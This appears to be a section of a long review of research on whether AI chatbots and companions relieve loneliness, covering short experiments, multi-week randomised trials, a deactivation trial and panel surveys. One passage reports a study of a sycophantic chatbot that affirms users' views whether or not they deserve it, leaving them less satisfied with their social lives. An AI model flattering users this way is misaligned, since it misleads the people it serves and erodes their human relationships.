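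By April 2024 the gap between predicted and reported relief had nearly closed. The researchers asked 246 people to imagine a week of daily chats, and these participants predicted that each chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points on average. Another group that had the chats reported a drop of 5.9 points. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all seven days. They think ChatGPT's popularity may have raised expectations. If so, low expectations are now a weaker explanation of why lonely people don't try an agent.

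### A week of daily conversations

In the week-long experiment, one group chatted with a new version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. This version used GPT-4, remembered details from earlier days and had instructions to be caring but not overenthusiastic. A control group rated their loneliness once a day and did nothing else. The analysis covers the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

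Loneliness fell after every daily session, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. It fell most on the first day and by similar amounts on the other six. So the relief didn't wear off within a week, as it might have if it had come only from novelty.

The chatbot's benefit also didn't grow over time. Between the second day and the fifth, the average loneliness score fell by 4 points in both groups, from 37.1 to 33.1 in the control group and from 32.9 to 28.9 after chatting in the chatbot group. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have felt like a caring check-in even to people who had no chatbot. People may also give milder answers when they see the same questions again.

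The ratings people gave *before* each chat are the most informative about lasting effects, and they show no sign that the relief lasted until the next day. If it had, chatbot users should have started each day's session less lonely than the control group. They averaged 36.6 before chatting over the week, while the control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth.

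*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* changed its description of the effect accordingly. The preprint's summary said that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", while the published version refers to "momentary reductions". De Freitas (2026) goes further in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and writes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

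More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23 per cent) than out of the control group (14 per cent), probably because the chats took about 20 minutes a day and the control survey took less than two. People who disliked Jessie may have been the first to leave, but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

### Which features of the chatbot mattered

In May 2024 the team compared three chatbots, all based on GPT-4, in a study of 1,381 people. One was the caring Jessie. Another was an assistant that would discuss any topic but had instructions to be formal and avoid emotional replies. The third converted units, did basic arithmetic, corrected grammar and declined all other requests.

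After 15 minutes, participants rated their loneliness again. They also rated how far they felt heard, using three statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot performed, using five statements such as "The chatbot was able to keep track of context". All the scales had 100 points:

| Chatbot | Feeling heard | Performance | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
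| Caring companion | 70.6 | 82.3 | −8.7 |
| Formal assistant | 24.9 | 68.9 | −2.1 |
| Limited chatbot | 11.5 | 51.2 | +0.5 |

This is the strongest of the experiments. The groups were large, and everyone typed to a machine for the same time, so the extra relief from Jessie can't have come from having something to do for 15 minutes. The effect was half a standard deviation compared with the limited chatbot.

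The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. The first part of the calculation is how much more heard people felt with Jessie than with the assistant, which was 45.8 points. The second is how feeling heard relates to relief among people who used the same chatbot and thought it performed equally well. Each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.133 points more relief. Multiplying the two gives the share of the effect that passes through feeling heard:

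45.8 × 0.133 ≈ 6.1 points

The whole difference in relief between the two chatbots was 6.6 points, so feeling heard could account for nearly all of it. The same calculation for performance gives about 1.2 points. (The preprint's text gives 2.7, but it seems to have swapped this figure with the one for the limited chatbot.)

Participants were randomly assigned, so the first part of this calculation shows that Jessie's instructions made people feel more heard. The second part, the link between feeling heard and feeling less lonely, is only a correlation. Suppose one man enjoys Jessie's jokes and another finds them tiresome. The first will probably report feeling less lonely and also rate Jessie higher for seeing things from his point of view, even if only the jokes made him less lonely. The mediation analysis would then wrongly attribute his relief to feeling heard.

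The published version also tests whether people feel better because they have talked about themselves or because they have been distracted, and reports that neither explanation is enough on its own. According to a summary of De Freitas's October 2025 talk, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling, which involves self-disclosure, or YouTube, which is a distraction. This makes it more plausible that people feel less lonely because they feel heard, but they may simply enjoy the conversation. A better test would compare two equally warm and funny chatbots, only one of which responded to what the person had said.

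The comparison also doesn't show that companion apps work better than general-purpose assistants, because ChatGPT is usually much friendlier than the formal assistant was. Unlike Jessie's messages, every message from the formal assistant also carried the notice "Message generated by AI system".

### Replies labelled as human or AI

Several experiments have tested whether telling people that a reply came from an AI changes how they respond to it. The simplest design gives everyone the same text and changes only the stated author. Rubin, Li and colleagues used this design in nine studies with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply. When the reply was labeled as human-written, they rated it as more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading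 it. Ratings also fell when participants suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human author had used AI to help.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about a thousand people read the same medical advice under different labels. They found it more empathic when they thought a human had written it than when they thought AI had, but the penalty for the AI label was fairly small, at 0.27 standard deviations. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone.

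In real use, an agent and a person would say different things, so Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak varied the true author and the label separately in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). AI's messages made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans, but believing that a message came from AI made them feel less heard. USC (2024), the researchers' university, reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out. The negative effect was smaller among people who felt positive about AI, so it may shrink as people get used to AI.

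How much better AI is than humans at making people feel heard depends heavily on who the humans are. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined situations such as a father's death and chose whether to read a truthfully labelled reply from a human or from AI. In one study, 196 students chose the human 58 per cent of the time, but rated the AI replies 0.84 points higher on a 7-point scale for making them feel heard. Five student research assistants had written the human replies. When the researchers used replies from trained crisis responders and other people whose replies had been rated highly, the AI's lead shrank to 0.21 points, and participants chose the human 62 per cent of the time.

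Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found a less favourable result for partners identified as AI. In two studies, 492 people took part in a text exchange meant to make strangers feel close quickly. AI created more closeness than human partners did in the emotional exchanges, but only when participants thought it was human.

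A supportive message sometimes leaves people less anxious if they think it came from AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 people to imagine arriving late for work at a bookshop and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about how this made them feel, and then all heard the same supportive message. Those who thought it came from AI were less anxious than those who thought it came from a coworker, scoring 3.2 instead of 3.7 out of 5, or 0.57 standard deviations lower. They also worried less about being judged. In a second study, with 1,099 people, the difference in anxiety was 0.30 standard deviations, and a message said to come from a stranger at a support hotline did no better than one said to come from a coworker.

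Raveendhran and Foulk collected these data in 2021, when most people had never talked to a language model. But the explanation fits the Reddit discussions in which people valued an agent because it doesn't judge. It may also explain why the results conflict. Rubin and colleagues mainly asked people how empathic the reply was, and kind words seem to mean less when they come from a machine. Raveendhran and Foulk asked people how anxious they felt after a potentially embarrassing episode, where a machine has an advantage because its opinion of them doesn't matter.

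None of these experiments was mainly about loneliness. In a small comparison by De Freitas and his colleagues, loneliness fell by 9.9 points among people who thought Jessie was human and by 6.8 points among those who knew she was not. With 32 and 54 people in the groups, that difference could easily be chance. The 6.8-point fall still shows that people can get relief from a partner they know is artificial.

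### Expectations, paid participants and older models

Participants in the loneliness experiments could easily guess what the researchers were studying, because they answered the same questions about loneliness before and after chatting with a caring character. One comprehension check even asked whether the topic was loneliness, joint pain or nutritional advice. Some people may have reported an improvement because they thought they should.

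De Freitas and his colleagues dealt with part of this problem in another experiment, in which 713 people rated their loneliness only after chatting. Those who talked to Jessie averaged 25.6, and those who talked to the limited chatbot, which would only convert miles into kilometres, averaged 36.9. So the effect doesn't depend on asking people twice. But people who have just spent 15 minutes with a sympathetic companion still have more reason to expect a benefit than people who used the limited chatbot. Expectations probably don't explain the whole effect, because in the first experiment people felt better than they had predicted.

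The participants were American adults who do online studies for pay, and the researchers did not select them for loneliness. Their average loneliness before chatting was usually in the thirties on the 100-point scale. According to the summary of De Freitas's talk, lonelier people benefited more. However, as in the Japanese robot trial, lonelier people might have improved anyway, so researchers would have to compare them with equally lonely people who did something else.

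The models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, are also several generations behind the agents people use in late 2026, which converse more fluently and often by voice. A current agent would probably make people feel at least as heard as Jessie did. It is less clear whether it would relieve more loneliness, because people may now expect the quality of conversation that impressed them in 2023.

### From momentary relief to everyday loneliness

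The experiments give good evidence that a caring chatbot makes people feel somewhat less lonely straight after a conversation. How much this changes a person's life depends largely on how long the relief lasts, and De Freitas and his colleagues measured it only as the chat ended and then again the next day. Suppose a woman is awake for 16 hours, and a daily chat lowers her loneliness by 6 points. If the relief lasts for one hour, her average loneliness over the day falls by:

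6 × 1/16 ≈ 0.4 points

If it lasts for eight hours, her average falls by 3 points. If it lasts for only one, the change would be almost impossible to notice in a questionnaire about how she usually feels, though that hour might matter a lot to her, especially if it is the hour before she tries to sleep. For someone alone in a hotel for two nights, an easier evening may be all they want.

For someone who is lonely most of the time, it matters more whether the relief leads to more or less contact with other people. The experimenters asked how people felt but did not track what they did next. De Freitas and his colleagues leave the effect on conversations between people to future research.

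Longer studies give reasons for doubt. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a 2026 trial, people who stopped using AI became less lonely than those who carried on. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students' mood improved straight after they texted a chatbot, but they were no less lonely by the end. Students who texted a fellow student did become less lonely. De Freitas replies that these students had briefly met their partners in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

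## Randomised trials lasting weeks

In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues, each chat left people feeling less lonely, but by the next day they were about as lonely as people without a chatbot. Trials lasting two to four weeks are a better test of whether daily conversation changes people's general level of loneliness. So far, most have found no sign that it does. In one trial, researchers took AI away from people who already used it, and those people became slightly less lonely.

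### Daily chats compared with other daily activities

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, mostly at the University of British Columbia (UBC), ran the two-week trial with students mentioned earlier. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the 296 participants were all in their first semester, when many students have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. The researchers randomly assigned each student a daily task: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day.

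Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to listen, show empathy and be a supportive friend. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was a person or Sam, so the amount of texting can't explain the results. By the fifteenth day, loneliness on the UCLA scale had fallen by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person, and by about 2 per cent among both those who texted Sam and those who wrote the daily sentence.

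These percentages are easier to judge as points. In Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, the average student is described as rarely feeling very isolated at the start. If that means an average answer of "rarely" to all 20 questions, the starting total was 40, and the falls were:

40 × 0.09 = 3.6 points with a person

40 × 0.02 = 0.8 points with Sam or the daily sentence

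Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than others did after writing their sentence. They didn't feel less lonely, and Li thinks this is because they had no chance to give something back. The team analysed the messages and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. This fits Shechtman and Horowitz's finding that people put less work into a relationship when they think their partner is a program. But the trial doesn't test Li's explanation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to give more or less empathy.

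A simpler explanation is that the human partner could become a friend. The pairs had met briefly in the laboratory and attended the same university, so either student could invite the other to a study group. By the end, a third of the students in this group had exchanged contact details, while very few in the chatbot group kept talking to Sam. A new acquaintance could improve a student's answers to questions such as "How often do you feel that there are people you can turn to?" even if the texting itself was dull. This explanation makes no difference to a university deciding what to offer new students, since an acquaintance is a real benefit. It matters more to a truck driver choosing between a chatbot and an anonymous stranger on a helpline, because neither is likely to become a friend. To compare those two, researchers would need pairs who knew they would never meet.

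UBC also cautions that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. With roughly 100 students per group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a similar trial that lasted a week longer. It randomly assigned 183 people to spend 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games by text. According to De Freitas's summary, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Word games are a good comparison because they also give people something to do on a screen every day. A follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the games had been more habit-forming than the companion, which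 is some evidence against the idea that everyone who tries a companion gets hooked.

Some people in the chatbot group did report that the chats affected their dealings with others. Those who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, as Epley and colleagues' theory of anthropomorphism predicts, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects. But these are correlations, since neither the desire for connection nor anthropomorphism was randomly assigned, and the trial's randomised comparison found no difference between the groups.

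### Assigned conditions and chosen use

Other trials gave nearly all participants a chatbot and varied which kind they got. These trials can show whether one kind is better or worse than another, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the largest of these trials to measure loneliness as a separate outcome, with 981 people over four weeks. Fang and colleagues assigned participants to type, to talk to a neutral voice, or to talk to a more engaging voice. They also assigned each participant to personal conversations, non-personal conversations, or conversations on any topic they chose, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The participants and chatbots exchanged more than 300,000 messages, about 11 a day for each participant.

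Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these. The first version was more positive, and 404 Media quotes its statement that some kinds of chatbot "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The revised result should replace the earlier one.

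The conditions changed how people and the chatbot talked to each other, so the lack of an effect isn't because participants ignored their instructions. About 327 people used each of the three modes, enough to make a large difference between voice and text unlikely. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that a month of using voice would leave people less lonely, or more dependent, than a month of using text. Someone who wants company on a long drive may still prefer voice, which is safer than typing.

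The link between heavier use and loneliness is only a correlation, because participants largely chose how long to talk. Heavier users also did worse on the other outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it as a companion tended to depend on it more and to have more trouble controlling their use.

The assigned conditions had no effect, but this doesn't show that heavy use is harmless. Fang and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to a few minutes or several hours of use a day, so the trial didn't test the effect of several hours. On this question it is a four-week observational study, and its evidence is about as strong as that of other studies that follow users.

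### Warmer and more agreeable chatbots

Companion apps tend to be warm and personal, so it matters whether warmth itself has lasting effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a language model's warmth much more precisely than written instructions allow.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, to push those numbers towards replies that seek a relationship. Such replies include jokes, expressions of emotion, claims about personal experiences and signs of interest in the user. The researchers then added the vector to the model's internal numbers in different amounts:

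steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its warmest and most personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used these three settings and the two halfway between them, all with Meta's Llama 3.1. Steering is harder for users to undo than written instructions. When the researchers simulated a user asking for a change of manner, the steered models' behaviour moved by less than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale, while models with written instructions dropped by about four points.

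In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the formal, relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the formal models more. They never found the warmer models more helpful.

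Attachment lasted better than enjoyment. On a 100-point scale, users of the warmer models were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Most of these effects were largest at a setting of +0.5 and weaker at +1, where the model may have seemed excessive. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one set to about +0.3, fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

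Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect of a chatbot's warmth on social health, which they scored from questions about loneliness and about contact with friends and family. The warmer models improved the score by 0.04 standard deviations compared with the colder ones (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so a month with a warm chatbot rather than a cold one probably improves social health by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. In De Freitas's experiments, by contrast, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness clearly more than a formal one immediately after a single conversation.

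Memory also made no difference to people's social health after a month in Kirk's trial, although they noticed whether their model remembered them. This result is relevant to De Freitas's objection that the students' chatbot in Li's trial may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Everyone in the trial talked to AI, so it doesn't show that talking to AI is useless. To get around this, Kirk and colleagues compared the participants with 1,506 others who had talked to a model only once. People who had discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than this group, while those who had discussed their feelings for a month had about the same. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the month or the single session, and someone who signs up for 20 conversations may have more free time, or a steadier routine, than someone who signs up for one.

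The stronger finding is that people randomly assigned to discuss their feelings had worse emotional health after the month than those assigned to discuss politics, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations. That is a weak reason for someone who talks to an agent on lonely evenings to discuss politics instead of their feelings.

Kirk and colleagues also worry about people who come to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern seen in addiction, and they put 23 per cent of participants in this group. That share isn't alarming by itself, because wanting and liking can each rise or fall, and random changes in ratings would put about a quarter of participants in each of the four combinations. The effect of the warmer models is more informative, as they added about one case for every 23 people who used them.

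Even that result depends on how the researchers measured wanting. Each week they asked people how sad they were that the conversations had finished. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when the study was about to end, and people may miss a pleasant paid routine without being dependent on a chatbot. In another test, 44 per cent of participants took the time to say goodbye to their AI. The odds of doing so were double those after a single conversation, which the researchers describe as twice as likely. The share after a single conversation would be about 28 per cent, so saying goodbye was a little over one and a half times as common.

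Warm models also tend to agree with their users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of agreement separately in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A sycophantic model affirms a user's views whether or not they deserve it. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a neutral version, a version that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, chosen because easy agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting sleep.

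People with the agreeable version were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 standard deviations lower). They spent as much time with other people, so they seem to have enjoyed that time a little less. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on the 7-point scale, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think that comparing people with the AI made human company somewhat less enjoyable. Their mediation analysis supports this, but it has the same weakness as De Freitas's, because the researchers didn't assign how understood anybody felt.

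A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests how displacement might begin. After one conversation about a problem, 592 people rated how they expected a talk about it with a friend, relative or partner to go. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to work harder to be understood. They also felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked about the problem enough. The displacement hypothesis predicts this loss of interest in talking to someone, but it didn't lead to less time with people in the three-week trial.

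That trial compared how two kinds of AI affected people's satisfaction with their social lives. The researchers measured this every week, but the group without AI answered questions only at the beginning and the end, so the trial doesn't show that agreeable chatbots are worse for people's social lives than no chatbot. Social satisfaction also isn't the same as loneliness, although someone who enjoys their friends less may well become lonelier.

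A user who wants to avoid this effect may have to choose a less pleasant agent. When 500 other people tried all three styles unlabelled, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, largely because they felt best understood by it and found it easy to talk to, not because they found its advice more useful.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Dora Zhao of Stanford University and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the websites of the most common assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices. The trial ran from May to July 2026.

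Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support (by 0.10). In daily questionnaires they reported dealing with more people, and the difference between the groups grew over the two weeks. Their general emotional state, wellbeing and time spent working didn't change significantly.

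Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of consulting ChatGPT. About 8 per cent of the comments explicitly mentioned turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have got from AI, and 19 per cent described seeking more contact in general. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. But 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives, and 9 per cent described worse or mixed experiences.

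Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was somewhat larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. People who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

The results call for caution, partly because participants knew which group they were in. Those in the two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the others could earn less than $6. People who have just given something up for a fortnight may want to believe that it did them good. Dropout was also uneven, with 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group not completing the final survey. Adjusting for this gave similar results, but no adjustment can fully recover the missing answers. On the other hand, about a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had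 used AI when they shouldn't have, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

A grant from OpenAI covered payments to participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis. It's also hard to see how OpenAI would gain from a finding that people are less lonely without its product.

The trial provides little evidence about companionship. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT most often for work and other practical tasks, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3 per cent of their conversations. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to an agent every night because nobody else is awake would be among the least likely to agree. The trial therefore suggests that practical use can displace small occasions for human contact, but it doesn't show that lonely people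 who rely on an agent for company would feel better without it.

### The effect in points on a loneliness scale

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is half of what Cohen's rule of thumb calls small. To turn it into points, we need to know how widely scores spread, and the paper reports its results only in standard deviations. If scores on the 20-question UCLA scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, the spread assumed in earlier examples, the effect is:

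0.10 × 10 = 1 point on a scale from 20 to 80

The effect would be 0.8 points if the spread were 8 points, and 1.2 points if it were 12. A person's score drops by one point when they change one of their 20 answers from "sometimes" to "rarely".

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect, calculated from the published significance test, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, or 0.1 to 1.9 points if the standard deviation is again assumed to be 10 points. The difference at the follow-up was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations, or 1.6 points.

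| Comparison | Estimated difference in loneliness | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Texting a student instead of writing a daily sentence | 2.8 points lower | Starting total of 40 |
| BOCCO emo robot instead of waiting | 3.1 points lower | None |
| Two weeks without AI instead of one day | 1.0 point lower | Standard deviation of 10 |

By this rough comparison, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness nearly three times as much as giving up AI. Nobody would notice a one-point drop in their own loneliness, but an average drop of one point across hundreds of millions of users might include many people whose loneliness didn't change and some whose loneliness fell by 5 or 10 points. Participants' comments fit this pattern, since about as many reported improvements in their social lives as reported little or no change.

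### Adding an agent and removing one

Even if giving up AI makes people less lonely, the trials don't show that starting to use it makes them lonelier by the same amount. There are good reasons why the two effects might differ.

Trials that add an agent usually add a small amount of one activity. Li's students were given an artificial supportive friend to text each day, and Guingrich and Graziano's participants got 10 minutes with a companion. People in the comparison groups could presumably still ask ChatGPT about their essays. Such trials therefore measure the effect of adding a little artificial companionship to everything else people do, including their other uses of AI.

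Zhao and colleagues removed almost everything at once, from people who had already organised part of their lives around it. A man who has used ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking his colleague how to fix a spreadsheet. If he loses ChatGPT, he has to ask her again, and they may end up having lunch. Someone using a chatbot for the first time hasn't lost that habit yet, so a two-week trial could miss the harm. In line with this, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among people who used it for more time each day. This is only a hint, because people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

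The average can also conceal opposite effects. Consider Joel and Marta again, the two travellers in Lisbon. Without the agent, Joel asks the hotel receptionist where to eat and gets a conversation out of it, while Marta loses the only company she has in the evenings. Suppose that 95 per cent of the people in a removal trial are like Joel and become 1.2 points less lonely, and 5 per cent are like Marta and become 3 points lonelier (these numbers are invented):

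0.95 × (−1.2) + 0.05 × 3 = −0.99 points

The average would be almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues found, even though giving up AI had hurt everybody who used it for company.

With these differences in mind, the main results fit together fairly well:

| Trial | What the researchers randomly varied | Weeks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | Supportive chatbot or a daily sentence | 2 | No difference in loneliness |
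| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | 3 | No difference in loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and type of conversation | 4 | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder model | 4 | More attachment, no clear difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable or neutral model | 3 | Lower satisfaction with social life, same time with people |
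| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 | Slightly less loneliness, more contact in person |

The simplest interpretation is that a daily chat is pleasant for a few minutes but barely changes people's general loneliness, at least in the first month. Giving up AI reduced loneliness slightly, probably more because users asked other people for help instead than because they lost an artificial companion. Still, artificial companionship itself may make people slightly lonelier. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would have been too small to detect in Li's trial or in the trial with word games, which had fewer participants.

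The exception is the Japanese trial of BOCCO emo. It may have found a benefit where the chatbot trials didn't because its participants were lonely and lived alone, or because people wrote the robot's sympathetic replies. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with a total of 190 participants. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23. The three trials' results varied so much that their average is almost no help in predicting how the agents would affect another group of older people.

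Dunn told UBC that students have plenty of other chances to meet someone, but that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Most participants in the chatbot trials weren't particularly lonely or isolated, so the trials can't rule this out. But the possible harms don't seem to be confined to people with few friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the agreeable chatbot didn't change people's preference for advice from AI any more if they had weaker social networks.

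## Studies that follow users or read their conversations

The randomised trials of chatbots lasted at most four weeks, and most participants talked to the chatbot because researchers had asked them to. People who choose a companion app may use it for years. No trial seems to have tested such long use, so the evidence on it comes from researchers who survey the same people repeatedly or read conversations that users share. They have mostly found that people who turn to chatbots for company are worse off than others. Chatbots may be harming these people, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek their company.

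### How a helpful chatbot could have lonelier users

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults (all numbers here are invented). 200 of them are lonely and score 55 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, and the other 800 score 35. When a companion app becomes available, half of the lonely adults and a tenth of the others start using it, and it lowers each user's score by 2 points.

| | Users | Non-users |
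|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 100 people, scoring 53 | 100 people, scoring 55 |
| Everyone else | 80 people, scoring 33 | 720 people, scoring 35 |
| Average score | 44.1 | 37.4 |

A researcher who surveyed the town once would find users 6.7 points lonelier than non-users, even though the app had helped every user. Without the app, the same users would have averaged 46.1.

Adjusting for something related to loneliness, such as number of friends, would remove only part of this misleading gap. A researcher who had also surveyed the town before the app arrived would do better, because they would see the users' average fall from 46.1 to 44.1 while the non-users' average stayed the same.

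Even repeated surveys can mislead if people start using a chatbot just as their lives get worse, such as after a divorce. Random assignment deals with this problem too. Most of the randomised trials found no lasting effect of chatbots on loneliness, though in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* people became slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI.

### Four surveys in a year

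Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to find out which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that they surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times at four-month intervals. In all, 2,149 people answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four.

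Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. These purposes included companionship and regular social conversation, but also advice on life decisions, so some users may not have wanted company. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent of people reported some social use. The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

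A common method for such data is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It divides each answer into the person's usual level and their departure from it at that survey, and then uses only the departures to predict what happens next:

isolation now − usual isolation = a × (isolation last time − usual isolation) + b × (chatbot use last time − usual use) + other influences

A second equation predicts chatbot use in the same way. Suppose Ana usually rates her isolation 6 out of 7 and talks to a chatbot daily, while Ben usually rates his 2 and hardly ever talks to one. In a one-off survey, the two of them would count as evidence that chatbot use is associated with loneliness. The difference between them doesn't affect b, which is estimated only from people's departures from their own usual levels. Suppose Ben's use rises 2 points above its usual level in spring, while his isolation is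 at its usual level. If b is 0.1, the model predicts that by summer his isolation will be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points above its usual level.

This removes the effect of some people always being lonelier than others, which caused the misleading gap in the town. But estimating a person's usual level takes several surveys. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* had three, and its model failed to converge, meaning the calculation did not settle on an answer. The study instead used a model that mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person. In that model, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. Feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Those links could partly arise because anxious students like chatbots more.

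Folk and Dunn describe their findings in terms of change:

| Measure of loneliness | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant effect |

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the changes should be "relatively subtle", and thinks chatbots affect people's feelings of isolation more than their stable view of their social lives.

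That may be right, but the harmful effect also appeared in only one of two tests. If chatbot use had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.95²). Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Loneliness predicted chatbot use on both measures, so the evidence for that direction is stronger.

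They also asked about major events such as relocations and breakups. Breakups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the results. A slowly fading friendship or a spell of depression could still explain them. More than half of the participants missed at least one survey.

If both directions are real, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. How far this would go depends on the size of the effects. Suppose each one is 0.1 standard deviations. Someone who becomes a full standard deviation more isolated would then use chatbots 0.1 standard deviations more after four months, and that extra use would add this much isolation after another four:

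0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations

Such a weak loop would soon fade. Average social use of chatbots also didn't change significantly over the year, so there is no sign of the loop escalating among typical users, although it still could for a few people.

The same method has given a more favourable result for social use of the internet. In *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, researchers followed 1,923 older Dutch adults through four surveys between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey, by 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. The researchers found no evidence that the number of people participants were often in contact with explained this association.

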